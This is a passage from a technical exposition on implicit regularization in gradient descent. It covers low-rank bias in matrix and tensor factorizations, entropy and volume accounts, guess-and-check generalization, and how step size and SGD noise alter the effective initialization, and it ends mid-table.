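Later the second eigenvalue also reaches its target, and W ends with rank 2. Only one matrix fits the data, so the endpoint can't show whether gradient descent favors one solution over another. W has low rank only temporarily, which would affect the result only if training stopped early. The low-rank stage also requires a gap between the eigenvalues. *Compressive Sensing* gives a guarantee for this stage and notes that the time interval it covers may be empty if the gaps are too small.

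### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues turned this pattern into greedy low-rank learning, an algorithm for factorizations W = UUᵀ with a convex loss f:

1. Begin with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Find the unit eigenvector u of −∇f(W) with the largest eigenvalue, and add √ε·u to U as a new column, for a tiny ε.
3. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it stops moving.
4. If −∇f(W) has no positive eigenvalue left, return W. Otherwise go back to step 2.

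Adding εuuᵀ to W lowers f by about ε times the eigenvalue of u, so the top eigenvector gives the fastest decrease. When step 4 returns W, no positive semidefinite matrix has a lower loss. In the example with eigenvalues 2 and 1, the algorithm learns the component with eigenvalue 2 in the first phase and adds the one with eigenvalue 1 in the second.

Greedy low-rank learning continues to adjust every column, unlike an older method called rank-one matrix pursuit, which keeps its earlier directions fixed and refits only their coefficients. In Li and colleagues' experiments, greedy low-rank learning generalized better when the true matrix had low rank.

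Their proof that gradient flow follows this algorithm is most complete for the first phase. There, they assume that the largest eigenvalue μ₁ of −∇f(0) is positive and larger than the second, μ₂, and that the starting matrix has a component along the top eigenvector. As the starting matrix shrinks, the flow approaches the same rank-one path of the algorithm for all such starts, after a time shift to account for the slow escape from zero. For eigenvalues 2 and 1, the error bound shrinks like the fifth root of the starting size, so a bound ten times smaller requires a start 100,000 times smaller.

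If the loss is analytic, and the rank-one path stays bounded and ends at a matrix that fits the data, then gradient flow ends at the same matrix in the double limit. The 4-by-4 counterexample depends on this theorem.

If the rank-one path ends somewhere that does not fit, gradient flow eventually leaves. Li and colleagues proved that every stationary point of the full-size factorization is either a global minimum or a saddle point that a random start avoids with probability one. Their theorem about the next phase needs further assumptions:

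- The flow comes arbitrarily close to the end of the previous phase as the start shrinks.
- The largest eigenvalue of −∇f at that point is unique.
- As the flow approaches the point, a fixed share of its remaining displacement lies along uuᵀ, where u is the new top eigenvector.

They expected these conditions to hold in general but left the proof to future work. In their experiments on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 percent of the entries revealed, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely as the initialization got smaller.

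With three or more layers, their theorems cover only the first phase of training, starting from a multiple of the identity. Depth clearly helps in that phase. When a rank-one matrix fits, and under an extra regularity condition, the unwanted second component shrinks at least in proportion to α, compared with the earlier estimate of α^(1−μ₂/μ₁) for two layers. For eigenvalues 2 and 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, that is roughly 0.000001 with three layers and 0.001 with two, apart from constant factors. Using more than three layers does not improve the order further. The difference between two and three layers fits a finding by Arora and colleagues that reducing their already small starting weights lowered the rank for two layers but made no visible difference for three.

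### Stopping above the minimum rank

A small change to the example with eigenvalues 2 and 1 shows that neither gradient flow nor the greedy algorithm always minimizes rank. In the changed version, only the diagonal entries, 2 and 1, are revealed, and the off-diagonal entry w is hidden. Setting w = √2 makes the determinant zero, so a rank-one solution exists.

The diagonal entries of UUᵀ are the squared lengths of the two rows of U. Gradient flow therefore rescales each row, without changing its direction, until its squared length matches the observed entry. The hidden entry ends at w = √2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the rows at initialization. Unless the rows start out parallel or opposite, the solution has rank 2, however small the initialization.

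Greedy low-rank learning also ends at rank 2. Its first phase learns the entry 2 using a column that is zero in the second row, and its second phase adds a separate column for the entry 1. The result always has w = 0, whereas gradient flow gives a value of w that depends on θ. The equivalence fails because the assumption about the displacement does not hold. While the second row has a small length s, w is of order s and the second diagonal entry is of order s². The share of the displacement along the required direction therefore goes to zero as s does, unless the rows are perpendicular.

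Rank therefore fails the standard requirement for a regularizer, since training can reach zero loss without minimizing rank. The nuclear norm meets the requirement here, but minimizing it doesn't determine w, because every positive semidefinite solution has nuclear norm 3.

Li and colleagues expected their algorithm to find a rank-one solution in most problems that have one, because gradient methods rarely get stuck at saddle points. The example is special because no revealed entry links the two rows. It is a symmetric case of the disconnected patterns that Bai, Zhao and Zhang studied, in which training also failed to find lower-rank solutions.

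### Hardness, ties and nearly zero singular values

Computational complexity gives a general reason to expect such failures. *Compressive Sensing* recalls that finding the sparsest solution of a system of linear equations is NP-hard. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero diagonal entries, so finding the lowest-rank matrix under linear constraints includes this problem as a special case and is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method, including gradient descent, can always minimize rank in polynomial time.

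Even when training reaches the lowest rank, rank may not determine which solution it finds. It takes 76 numbers to specify a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 2, so with fewer measurements there are typically infinitely many rank-2 solutions. *Compressive Sensing* describes experiments in which networks with three and four layers recovered such matrices from slightly more than 76 random measurements, while two-layer networks needed considerably more. Rank minimization alone would predict no difference between these networks.

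The theory of recovery lags behind these experiments. For two layers, the known guarantees for recovering a d-by-d matrix of rank r require a number of Gaussian measurements proportional to r²dκ⁶, where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. Comparable guarantees for three or more layers had not been proved as of 2026.

A further difficulty is that rank counts a singular value of 10⁻⁹ the same as a singular value of 1. From a balanced start with full rank, gradient flow keeps every singular value positive at any finite time, so the exact rank never falls. Researchers therefore measure continuous substitutes, and these can disagree. *Compressive Sensing* defines effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, instead of using the entropy formula given earlier. Compare a matrix that has one singular value of 1 and ten of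 0.1 with a matrix that has three singular values of 1:

| Measure | One singular value of 1, ten of 0.1 | Three singular values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 11 | 3 |
| Effective rank from entropy | 6.3 | 3 |
| Nuclear norm divided by largest singular value | 2 | 3 |

The first matrix has the higher rank by the first two measures and the lower rank by the third.

### Schatten quasi-norms

The Schatten-p quasi-norms with p below 1 are another continuous substitute for rank, and there is a good reason to connect them with depth. Suppose that each of L layers has one weight and that the weights multiply to σ > 0. Their squares add up to at least L·σ^(2/L), with equality when all the weights have the same size. For matrices, the corresponding minimum of the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the layers is

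L·(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …),

which is L times the Schatten-2/L measure raised to the power 2/L. Penalizing the squared weights of a linear network therefore amounts to a Schatten-2/L penalty on W. Two layers give the nuclear norm, and four give the Schatten-½ quasi-norm. With four layers, the 2-by-2 identity matrix costs 8 and the all-ones matrix costs only 5.7. As L grows, the sum in brackets approaches the rank.

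Gradient descent without a penalty does not follow the same sequence, as the earlier example by Arora and colleagues with commuting measurements shows. Adding 0.5 to each of the two free off-diagonal entries of the trained solution lowers the four-layer penalty from 8 to 7.7, and arbitrarily small additions lower it too, so the trained solution is not even a local minimum of the quasi-norm. Adding 1 instead gives a rank-one solution, which training also does not find.

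Arora and colleagues also point out that for three or more layers, gradient flow on the factors cannot move W in exactly the way gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty would.

*Compressive Sensing* states a theorem for diagonal linear networks with squared loss, nonnegative coefficients and every weight starting at α. At any depth L of two or more, the solution's ℓ1 norm approaches the minimum as α shrinks, whereas penalizing the squared weights would favour a small ℓ2/L quasi-norm. Depth does affect how small α has to be. On the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5 with α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an ℓ1 norm within 7.3 percent of the minimum for two layers, 0.29 percent for three and 0.005 percent for four.

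### Ranks for tensors

Tensors are arrays that can have more than two axes. Each component of a tensor factorization is built from one vector per axis, and each entry of the component is the product of one entry from each vector. A tensor's rank is the smallest number of such components that add up to it. Training such a factorization is equivalent to training a convolutional network with one hidden layer that multiplies its activations together, so the model is no longer linear.

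Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, presents work with Maman and Cohen that carries the growth law over to this model. If the vectors in each component start with equal lengths, the size c of a component obeys

dc/dt = N·c^(2−2/N)·g,

where N is the number of axes and g is again the pull of the data. This is the equation for singular values with axes in place of layers.

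They also proved that training follows a path of rank-one tensors for arbitrarily long if it starts close enough to zero. If all such paths converge to the same solution, training approaches it too. The proof uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and assumes that one component starts sufficiently larger than the others. With three or more axes, components grow faster than exponentially, so differences in their starting sizes matter even when they all start very close to zero. In two-layer matrix factorization, by contrast, the starting direction usually stops mattering in the first phase of training.

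In one experiment, gradient descent trained a factorization with 1,000 components on 2,000 entries of a four-axis tensor of rank 5. When the initialization was small enough, only five components grew substantially. With fewer entries, training found tensors of lower rank than the true one.

Razin also asked whether real data allow predictors of low tensor rank. Rank-one tensors with roughly 1,600 parameters separated one digit from the rest in black-and-white MNIST images far more accurately than they fitted shuffled labels or random images. The experiment used a numerical method to look for the best fit at each rank, so it is evidence about the data and does not test which predictor ordinary training selects.

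Deeper convolutional networks of this kind correspond to hierarchical tensor factorizations, which combine components in a tree. The same growth law favours low hierarchical tensor rank, which means weak dependence between distant parts of the input. This bias may help with images whose useful patterns are local, but it hurts when distant regions matter. Razin and colleagues countered it with an explicit penalty, which improved the performance of convolutional networks on tasks with long-range dependencies. Which functions count as low-rank therefore depends on the architecture.

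### Rank in ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, rank usually means the rank of a weight matrix. The two-point experiment by Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, described earlier, shows that training on the squared loss does not always minimize this rank. The line through both points is 0.8x − 0.6. Two hidden neurons can represent it with input weights and biases (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), which form a weight matrix of rank 1. When the weight matrix has rank 1, all the neurons switch on or off at the same value of x, so the network's function has at most one kink. The trained network had two kinks, so its weight matrix had rank 2.

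Minimizing the norm and minimizing the rank conflict here too, but training favors a low norm over a low rank, unlike in the matrix counterexamples. The line has a variation norm of 2, while the smallest variation norm of any function that fits the data is about 1.34, and a function needs two kinks to reach it.

*Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient flow on the squared loss may fail to minimize rank even approximately in ReLU networks, unlike in linear networks. This happens for most data sets of two examples. The paper also proves that sufficiently deep ReLU networks tend toward low rank in settings where the total norm of the weights is as small as possible.

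That positive result resembles the Schatten-2/L calculation, in which a small weight norm favours low rank more strongly as depth increases. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends the calculation to nonlinear networks. It shows that as depth grows, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function, suitably scaled, tends to a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. This result applies to training that keeps the weight norm small, for instance through weight decay, but does not show that training on the squared loss without a penalty finds functions of low rank.

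Weights can also tend towards low rank early in training without any penalty. *Compressive Sensing* describes how the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights first turn towards a few directions. If there are fewer directions than input coordinates, the weight matrix is nearly low-rank at this stage. The analysis holds only while the network's outputs are close to zero, so it does not determine the final rank.

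### Measurements in larger networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of weight matrices in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a Transformer language model. In all four, the large singular values grew disproportionately and the effective rank tended to fall during training. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank further.

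This looks like the behaviour of deep linear networks, but the explanation for those networks does not carry over directly. Their growth law for singular values requires the singular vectors of neighbouring layers to line up, which a balanced initialization ensures. Yunis found only weak alignment between neighbouring layers in the practical networks, so something else must contribute to the falling rank.

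Weight decay seems to explain only part of the tendency toward low rank. In one experiment, a one-layer Transformer was trained to add modulo a fixed number. With 30 percent of the data and strong weight decay, it first memorized its training examples and much later began to predict new ones correctly, just as the effective rank of its weights dropped. Without weight decay, the rank didn't drop and the network didn't generalize during the run. With 70 or 90 percent of the data, however, the weights reached low rank and the network generalized even without weight decay.

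Yunis also compared networks trained on true and random labels, and found that random labels led to weights of much higher rank. The rank reached in training therefore depends strongly on the data, but the comparison does not show whether training found the lowest rank that could fit either set of labels.

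## Could entropy or volume take the place of a norm?

Norms and rank both describe the function that a network has learned. Another proposal is to count the weight settings that compute that function. An overparameterized network can compute one function with many different weight settings, and some functions have far more settings than others. If training were equally likely to reach any zero-loss setting, it would usually end at a function that many of them share, and the regularizer would come from the architecture alone.

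Because weights vary continuously, counting the weight settings that produce a given matrix means measuring their volume. That volume depends on which settings one includes and how one measures them, and different choices can favour opposite kinds of matrices.

### The entropy of a deep linear network

Menon (2024), in *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, considers linear networks whose N layers are square matrices. He defines the Boltzmann entropy S(W) of an invertible product matrix W as the logarithm of the volume of the set of balanced weight settings that multiply to W. Gradient flow preserves balancedness, and without this restriction the volume would be infinite, since one can scale one layer up and another down indefinitely. The name comes from physics, where entropy counts the microscopic states behind one observable state. This entropy differs from the one in the effective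 rank.

For two layers of 2-by-2 matrices, one can work out the entropy by hand. Inserting a rotation Q between the layers gives (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁), which is the same product. As Q turns through 360 degrees, the eight weights trace a circle of radius √(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²). In a balanced factorization each of these squared norms equals σ₁ + σ₂, the nuclear norm of W, so the radius is √(2(σ₁ + σ₂)). Reflections give a second circle of the same size. The total length is 4π√(2(σ₁ + σ₂)), and hence

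S(W) = ½ log(σ₁ + σ₂) + constant.

The entropy grows with the nuclear norm. Matrices with a larger nuclear norm have a larger set of balanced weight settings, because their weights lie on larger circles.

Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, proved the general formula for d-by-d matrices with distinct, positive singular values:

S(W) = (N − 1) log c_d + ½ Σ log[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) / (σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))],

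where the sum runs over all pairs i < j and c_d is the volume of the set of d-by-d rotations and reflections. If two singular values are equal, the formula still has a finite limit. For 2-by-2 matrices, leaving out the constant first term, it gives:

| Singular values | Nuclear norm | Entropy, two layers | Entropy, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 1.99 and 0.01 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
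| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 1.21 |

The nearly rank-one matrix has the same entropy as the identity with two layers, but less with four. Depth therefore makes this entropy favour equal singular values, whereas it makes gradient descent favour unequal ones.

### Minimizing loss and entropy together

To turn the entropy into a rule for choosing solutions, Menon defines the free energy

F(W) = E(W) − S(W)/β,

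where E is the loss and β > 0 is an inverse temperature. Minimizing F trades a low loss against a high entropy, and as β grows the loss matters more. Menon and Yu connect this to noise that changes the weights without changing W. In the two-layer example, such noise moves the weights along their circle. A random step along the tangent ends slightly outside the circle, so the noise pushes towards larger circles and higher entropy.

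In *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (2025), Chen, Kotwal and Menon found the minimizers of F for "spectral" losses, which have the form g(f(σ₁) + … + f(σ_d)), with f convex and g nondecreasing, and so depend only on the singular values. Under mild further conditions, all the singular values are equal at the minimum of F, and their shared value is unique. For the loss ½‖W‖² with two layers of 2-by-2 matrices, that value is 1/(2√β), which is 0.5 for β = 1 and 0.05 for β = 100.

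The minimizers therefore have full rank. They are not unique as matrices, because multiplying a minimizer by a rotation leaves its singular values unchanged. Chen and colleagues showed that the singular vectors of the starting matrix determine which minimizer the gradient flow of F reaches.

The theorem doesn't cover how entropy affects which solution is reached in matrix completion, where the loss depends on particular entries and is not spectral. In the example just given, the loss has only one minimizer, W = 0, and the solutions approach it as β grows. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues described the role of entropy in matrix completion as an open question.

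### The conjecture about training without noise

Menon conjectured in 2024 that F has a single minimizer for each β, and that round-off errors make training select the limit of these minimizers as β goes to infinity, but he had no rigorous results. Menon and Yu's later version no longer mentions round-off. They conjecture that in problems such as matrix completion, the minima that gradient descent reaches are limits of the minimizers of F. This would connect ordinary training without added noise to an explicit function.

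A problem that Menon himself poses creates a difficulty for the conjecture. In it, a 2-by-2 matrix has both diagonal entries revealed as 1 and the other two hidden. The matrix with rows (1, t) and (0, 1) fits the revealed entries for every t, and its nuclear norm is √(t² + 4). As t grows, the loss stays at zero while the entropy grows without bound, at any depth. F therefore has no minimum for any β, so there are no minimizers whose limit training could converge to.

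Limiting the size of W would restore the minimizers, but choosing the solution with the highest entropy would still lead away from the solutions found in experiments. According to Menon, solutions in numerical experiments cluster around the all-ones matrix. Every solution has a nuclear norm of at least 2, and the all-ones matrix attains this minimum with only one nonzero singular value. The entropy formula therefore gives invertible matrices close to it nearly the lowest entropy possible for any solution.

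### Volume in the space of matrices

Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, had earlier proposed a volume that does favour low rank. It measures regions in the space of matrices W instead of the set of weights that produce a single W. Gradient flow on balanced layers is equivalent to gradient flow on W with a different distance. Under this distance, the length of a small change in W is the length of the smallest change in the balanced weights that produces it, as Menon and Yu later proved.

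When a singular value is near zero, even a small change in it requires a comparatively large change in the weights. Regions near low-rank matrices therefore contain more volume than their ordinary size suggests. For two layers of 2-by-2 matrices, the volume density is

2 / ((σ₁ + σ₂)√(σ₁σ₂)).

It is 1 for singular values 1 and 1, 7.1 for 1.99 and 0.01, and 0.25 for 2 and 2. It goes to infinity as the smaller singular value goes to zero.

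Cohen and colleagues compared this volume with the results of matrix completion. They simulated gradient flow from random starting entries with a standard deviation of 0.001. In one set of experiments they revealed only the diagonal of a 20-by-20 matrix, which leaves solutions of every rank from 1 to 20. They ran about 300 simulations at each depth. With three layers the solutions had low effective rank, and with ten layers they were mostly close to rank one. The equations have a limit for infinitely many layers, and this limit gave almost the same results as ten layers.

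In the 2-by-2 version, the revealed entries were 0.587 and 1.447, so a solution has rank one when its two hidden entries multiply to about 0.85. The rank-one solutions form a hyperbola in the plane of the hidden entries. In about 3,000 runs at each of several depths, the endpoints gathered near the hyperbola, most densely near its two bends.

The density is infinite everywhere on the hyperbola, so Cohen and colleagues compared how fast it grows nearby. When both diagonal entries are 1, their formula for infinite depth gives a density near the all-ones matrix about six times the density at the same small distance from the rank-one matrix with off-diagonal entries 3 and ⅓. This agrees with the clustering. But the rank-one solutions at the bends also have the smallest norm, so choosing the lowest rank and then the lowest norm would predict the same thing.

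Other simulations, designed to separate volume from rank, produced two results that could not have been predicted from rank alone. In problems with finitely many rank-deficient solutions, training reached only the lowest-rank solutions with the most volume around them. When every matrix in the space had the same rank, the endpoints of training clustered where the volume was largest.

Still, Cohen and colleagues said they were not ready to make the relation quantitative. A large volume also doesn't by itself explain why training would end there, because gradient flow follows a single path from its starting point and doesn't sample the space in proportion to volume.

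### Fitting the data by guessing

One can test the importance of volume more directly by finding weights without gradient descent. "Guess and check" repeatedly draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, until a draw fits the training data to within a chosen tolerance. The "volume hypothesis" is that among the weight settings that fit, those that predict well on new data have far more prior probability than those that don't. If it holds, guess and check should generalize well.

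*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting evidence on how well guess and check generalizes. Chiang and colleagues found that it generalized about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks got wider. Work by Buzaglo and colleagues also supports the view that random fitting generalizes well in certain cases. But Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and greater width helped only gradient descent.

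Alexander and colleagues then studied the recovery of low-rank matrices from linear measurements by matrix factorization, where they could compare the two methods with proofs. They judged each solution by its error on measurements orthogonal to the training measurements. The training data alone give no information about these orthogonal measurements.

### Wide networks

Their first theorem concerns networks of fixed depth whose activation is antisymmetric, such as the identity or tanh. The prior draws the weights independently from a symmetric distribution, scaled so that the outputs keep their size as the width grows. As the width goes to infinity, the probability that a draw generalizes if it fits the training data approaches the probability that an arbitrary draw does, so in the limit, selecting draws that fit does not improve generalization. For Gaussian weights, the difference between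 the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

In a two-layer linear network, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of as many random products as there are hidden units. When the network is very wide, these entries become independent Gaussian variables by the central limit theorem, so knowing some of them gives no information about the others. In the earlier completion problem with revealed entries 2, 1 and 1, the hidden entry would therefore be Gaussian with mean zero, whereas completing the matrix to rank one requires 0.5.

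Gradient descent behaves differently, according to a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues that Alexander and colleagues cite. The theorem covers two-layer linear networks with suitable measurements. Starting from small Gaussian weights, gradient descent with small steps reaches a low error after a known number of steps, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. Together, the two theorems gave the first proof that guess and check can generalize worse than gradient descent.

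Under a prior with independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, the most probable matrix that fits the data is the one with the least Frobenius norm. Training the matrix entries directly from zero gives the same solution. Prior volume therefore cannot explain the low-rank solutions that gradient descent finds in wide factorizations.

The experiments used two layers and 15 measurements of a 5-by-5 matrix of rank one. With linear and tanh activations, the median error of guess and check over eight trials rose with width to that of a single random draw that ignored the data, while gradient descent had a low error at every width. With a leaky ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, guess and check also got worse with width, and gradient descent did less well than with the other two activations. Ordinary ReLUs set so many entries to zero that guess and check needed too many draws to find a fit.

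The main width theorem keeps the tolerance on the training loss fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out that guess and check would generalize at any given width if the tolerance were small enough. Alexander and colleagues proved a version without a specified tolerance, but only under much stricter assumptions.

### Deep networks

Increasing depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem covers linear networks of fixed width, a target matrix with rank and norm both equal to one, and measurements that approximately preserve the size of every matrix of rank at most two. The prior is Gaussian, with the weights rescaled so that their product also has norm one. Among draws that fit the data, the probability that the test error exceeds a constant multiple of the training tolerance is at most on the order of 1/depth.

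A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. With 2-by-2 Gaussian layers, for instance, the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one typically halves with each added layer, so after ten layers it is around a thousandth. Most draws are therefore nearly rank one even before they are compared with the data, and the measurements are needed only to identify the right matrix among these.

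In experiments with networks of width five and up to ten layers, the error of guess and check fell with depth and approached that of gradient descent. Low-rank solutions in a deep factorization are therefore weak evidence that gradient descent has a special bias toward low rank, because random weights that fit the data would often give such solutions too. Wide, shallow factorizations are better for testing what gradient descent adds.

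The two theorems use different priors, since only the depth theorem rescales the product to norm one. That rescaling gives every guess the same norm as the target, so a guess can't be wrong by having the wrong norm. The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so they don't determine how deep a network of a given width must be before guessing works as well as training.

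## How much do the path, the step size and the noise change the solution?

Guess and check has no training path at all, and most of the theorems on norms and rank concern gradient flow, which follows a single smooth path. Ordinary training takes finite steps on random batches of data. Someone who calls its result path-dependent may mean any of four things:

- **Start:** runs from different initial weights end at different solutions.
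- **Order:** the same updates, or the same data, lead to a different solution in a different order.
- **Step size:** large steps lead to a different solution than small steps from the same start.
- **Noise:** random variation in the gradients, for instance from the choice of batches, changes the solution.

In linear regression, as shown earlier, only the start affects which zero-loss solution training reaches. In models that multiply weights together, the start, the path, the step size and the noise can all matter. A regularizer can easily depend on the start or the step size as part of the set-up. It could also depend on the order of the data, but a formula that needs the whole sequence of batches is hardly shorter than the training run.

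### The same updates in a different order

Li and colleagues approximated the early phase of matrix factorization, when W = UUᵀ is tiny, with the linear loss −½⟨Q, W⟩, where Q is a fixed symmetric matrix. Under this loss, gradient flow obeys dU/dt = QU, so U(t) = exp(tQ)U(0), where exp is the matrix exponential.

Start U at α times the identity and train on two losses in turn. In one, Q is the matrix A with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which makes the top-left entry of W grow. In the other, Q is the matrix B with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which makes the off-diagonal entry grow. After one unit of time on each, the entries of W, divided by α², are:

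| Training | Top left | Off-diagonal | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 18.98 | 15.21 | 12.59 |
| B, then A | 27.80 | 9.86 | 3.76 |
| A and B together | 18.48 | 11.24 | 7.24 |
| Switching every 0.1 units, A first | 18.13 | 11.46 | 7.65 |
| Switching every 0.1 units, B first | 18.94 | 11.05 | 6.84 |

The accumulated gradient with respect to W is the same in every row, but the matrices differ. Since α only scales the result, starting closer to zero doesn't reduce the relative differences. If A and B were both diagonal, the two orders would give the same matrix, as in the commuting case that Li and colleagues analysed.

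Order matters much less when training switches often. The off-diagonal entries differ by 5.35 after a single switch but by 0.41 when training alternates ten times. Shuffling well-mixed data should therefore have a smaller effect than training on one kind of data and then on another. These linear losses have no minimum, so the example shows how order changes the path but can't show how it selects among zero-loss solutions. An early difference can remain at zero loss if later training can't undo it, as happened with the weight that stopped changing when the ReLU neuron switched off.

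### How finite steps change the effective start

In the diagonal network wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², gradient flow would multiply uᵢ by e^a, while a finite step with the same gradient multiplies it by 1 + a. Since log(1 + a) is about a − a²/2, each step leaves uᵢ slightly smaller than gradient flow would, as if it had started from a smaller value. The same happens to vᵢ.

On the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, with all weights starting at 0.1, gradient flow ends at (0.16, 2.42). Gradient descent with step size 0.03 on the loss ½(w₁ + 2·w₂ − 5)² ends near (0.20, 2.40). Gradient flow would reach that point if u₁ had started at about 0.083 and u₂ at about 0.052, with similar reductions for v₁ and v₂.

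A smaller initialisation normally favours sparse solutions, but here the larger steps give a slightly less sparse one. The gradient for w₂ is twice that for w₁, so the shortfall in w₂ per step is about four times as large. This slows the growth of w₂ more than that of w₁, and w₂ is the only nonzero coefficient in the sparsest reachable solution, (0, 2.5).

Even and colleagues studied such effects in 2023, and *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the finding that finite steps alter the bias. In October 2026, *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* extended the analysis to any number of layers. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent converges to the point that gradient flow would reach from a perturbed start. The perturbation is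 the sum of contributions from every step, so it depends on the whole trajectory. Its size is at most proportional to the largest step size.

The paper proves a similar result for stochastic gradient descent with nonnegative coefficients. It also notes that the coefficients that move most receive the largest corrections, which does not directly promote sparsity. In its experiments, however, the perturbed start stayed close to the original even for moderate step sizes. The experiments used 20 measurements of a vector with 100 coefficients, three nonzero. Under a standard condition on the measurements, gradient flow and gradient descent both end close to the sparse vector if they start near zero.

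### How batch noise changes the effective start

Random batches have a different effect. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied the two-layer model by adding random fluctuations to gradient flow. They matched the fluctuations to those of SGD, which shrink with the square root of the loss and vanish when the model fits. They proved that, for small enough step sizes γ and with high probability, this noisy flow reaches a zero-loss point. The point minimizes the same potential as for gradient flow, except that the starting scale α for the i-th coefficient becomes

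α·exp(−2γ·mᵢ·∫L dt),

where mᵢ is the average square of the i-th input coordinate and the integral is the area under the training-loss curve. The more slowly the loss falls, the smaller the effective start and the closer the potential to the ℓ1 norm. If the input coordinates have similar scales, noise shrinks the effective start by a similar factor for every coefficient. This explains why noise favours sparsity, whereas the uneven correction from full-batch steps may not.

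Pesme and colleagues generated 40 examples from a vector with 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero. SGD found solutions with lower validation error than full-batch gradient descent did with the same step size. Of two SGD runs from the same start, the one with the larger area under its loss curve had the lower error. To test the formula, they computed the effective start from an SGD run and ran full-batch gradient descent from there, which ended at approximately the same point as SGD.

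The theorem guarantees a much smaller effect than these experiments show. Its bound on the step size contains a factor of 1/400. With the integral at its noise-free value, the largest permitted step reduces a small α by less than 0.1 percent. The experiments instead used the largest steps that still converged.

The form of the noise also matters, because the proof requires fluctuations that, like SGD's, move the gradient of the potential at the coefficients only along combinations of the inputs. Noise of equal strength in every direction would break the argument. When α is very large, the area under the loss curve appears to go to zero, so SGD and gradient descent should reach the same solution.

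### Can a regularizer known only after training explain anything?

Pesme and colleagues acknowledge that their minimization problem "only makes sense a posteriori", because the effective start depends on the random trajectory. Like the trivial regularizer described earlier, the problem can only be written down after training, so it fails the standard requirement for a regularizer.

The formula is still much more informative than the trivial regularizer. When the input coordinates have similar scales, one number selects a potential from a family known in advance, and that potential determines all 100 coefficients. Rerunning gradient descent from the effective start tested the formula, because the rerun could have ended at a different solution. The formula can also be used to predict, before training, that noise will make the solution sparser. Pesme and colleagues also bound the area under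 the loss curve in advance, up to constant factors.

A norm-based account explains less if every coefficient can have its own correction. On the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, choosing separate effective starts for w₁ and w₂ can make any point strictly between (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) the minimizer. The account could then fit any solution with two positive coefficients, so it explains the result only to the extent that the corrections are limited. For small steps, the bound from the October 2026 paper limits them. For large steps, a user may have to run the training to learn what the regularizer was.

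### Noise that does not fade

Batch noise disappears once the model fits every example, but a trainer can keep the noise by adding fresh random errors to the labels. In the diagonal network, label noise of strength δ adds δ² to the loss inside the integral, which shrinks the effective start further. Pesme and colleagues warn that too much label noise slows training or prevents convergence.

In the two-weight model w = uv, noise can erase the influence of the initial weights. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance u² − v², but Aladrah and colleagues show that a finite step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to w. When the step sizes add up to the same total, larger steps erase more of the imbalance. For example, if g is always 1 or −1, 100 steps of size 0.1 leave 37 percent of the original imbalance, while 1,000 steps of size 0.01 leave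 90 percent.

If g keeps fluctuating, the imbalance goes to zero regardless of its initial value. If g vanishes because the model fits the data, the decay stops and some imbalance can remain. Persistent noise can therefore remove one kind of path dependence and leave a fixed bias toward balanced weights.

A related preference appears in nonlinear networks. Pesme and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Blanc and colleagues that label noise implicitly penalizes the squared length of the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. For w = uv, the penalty is u² + v², which is smallest for a given w when u and v have equal magnitude. Aladrah and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The penalty depends on the training inputs but not directly on their labels, one of the restricted kinds of data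 dependence mentioned earlier.

### Step size and the start in image classifiers

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how strongly the initial weights affect trained networks. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from random initial weights at 25 scales between 0.1 and 2.5. They combined each scale with five optimizers and five batch sizes, and ran every combination with 10 seeds, for 6,250 runs in the main experiment. For each training method, they averaged the test accuracy over seeds at every scale and took the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

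With SGD, a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.001, the average accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Every scale reached more than 99.5 percent training accuracy, so fitting the data had not made the start irrelevant. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the difference almost unchanged. Other settings reduced it:

| Training method | Difference, batch size 16 (points) | Difference, batch size 128 (points) |
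|---|---|---|
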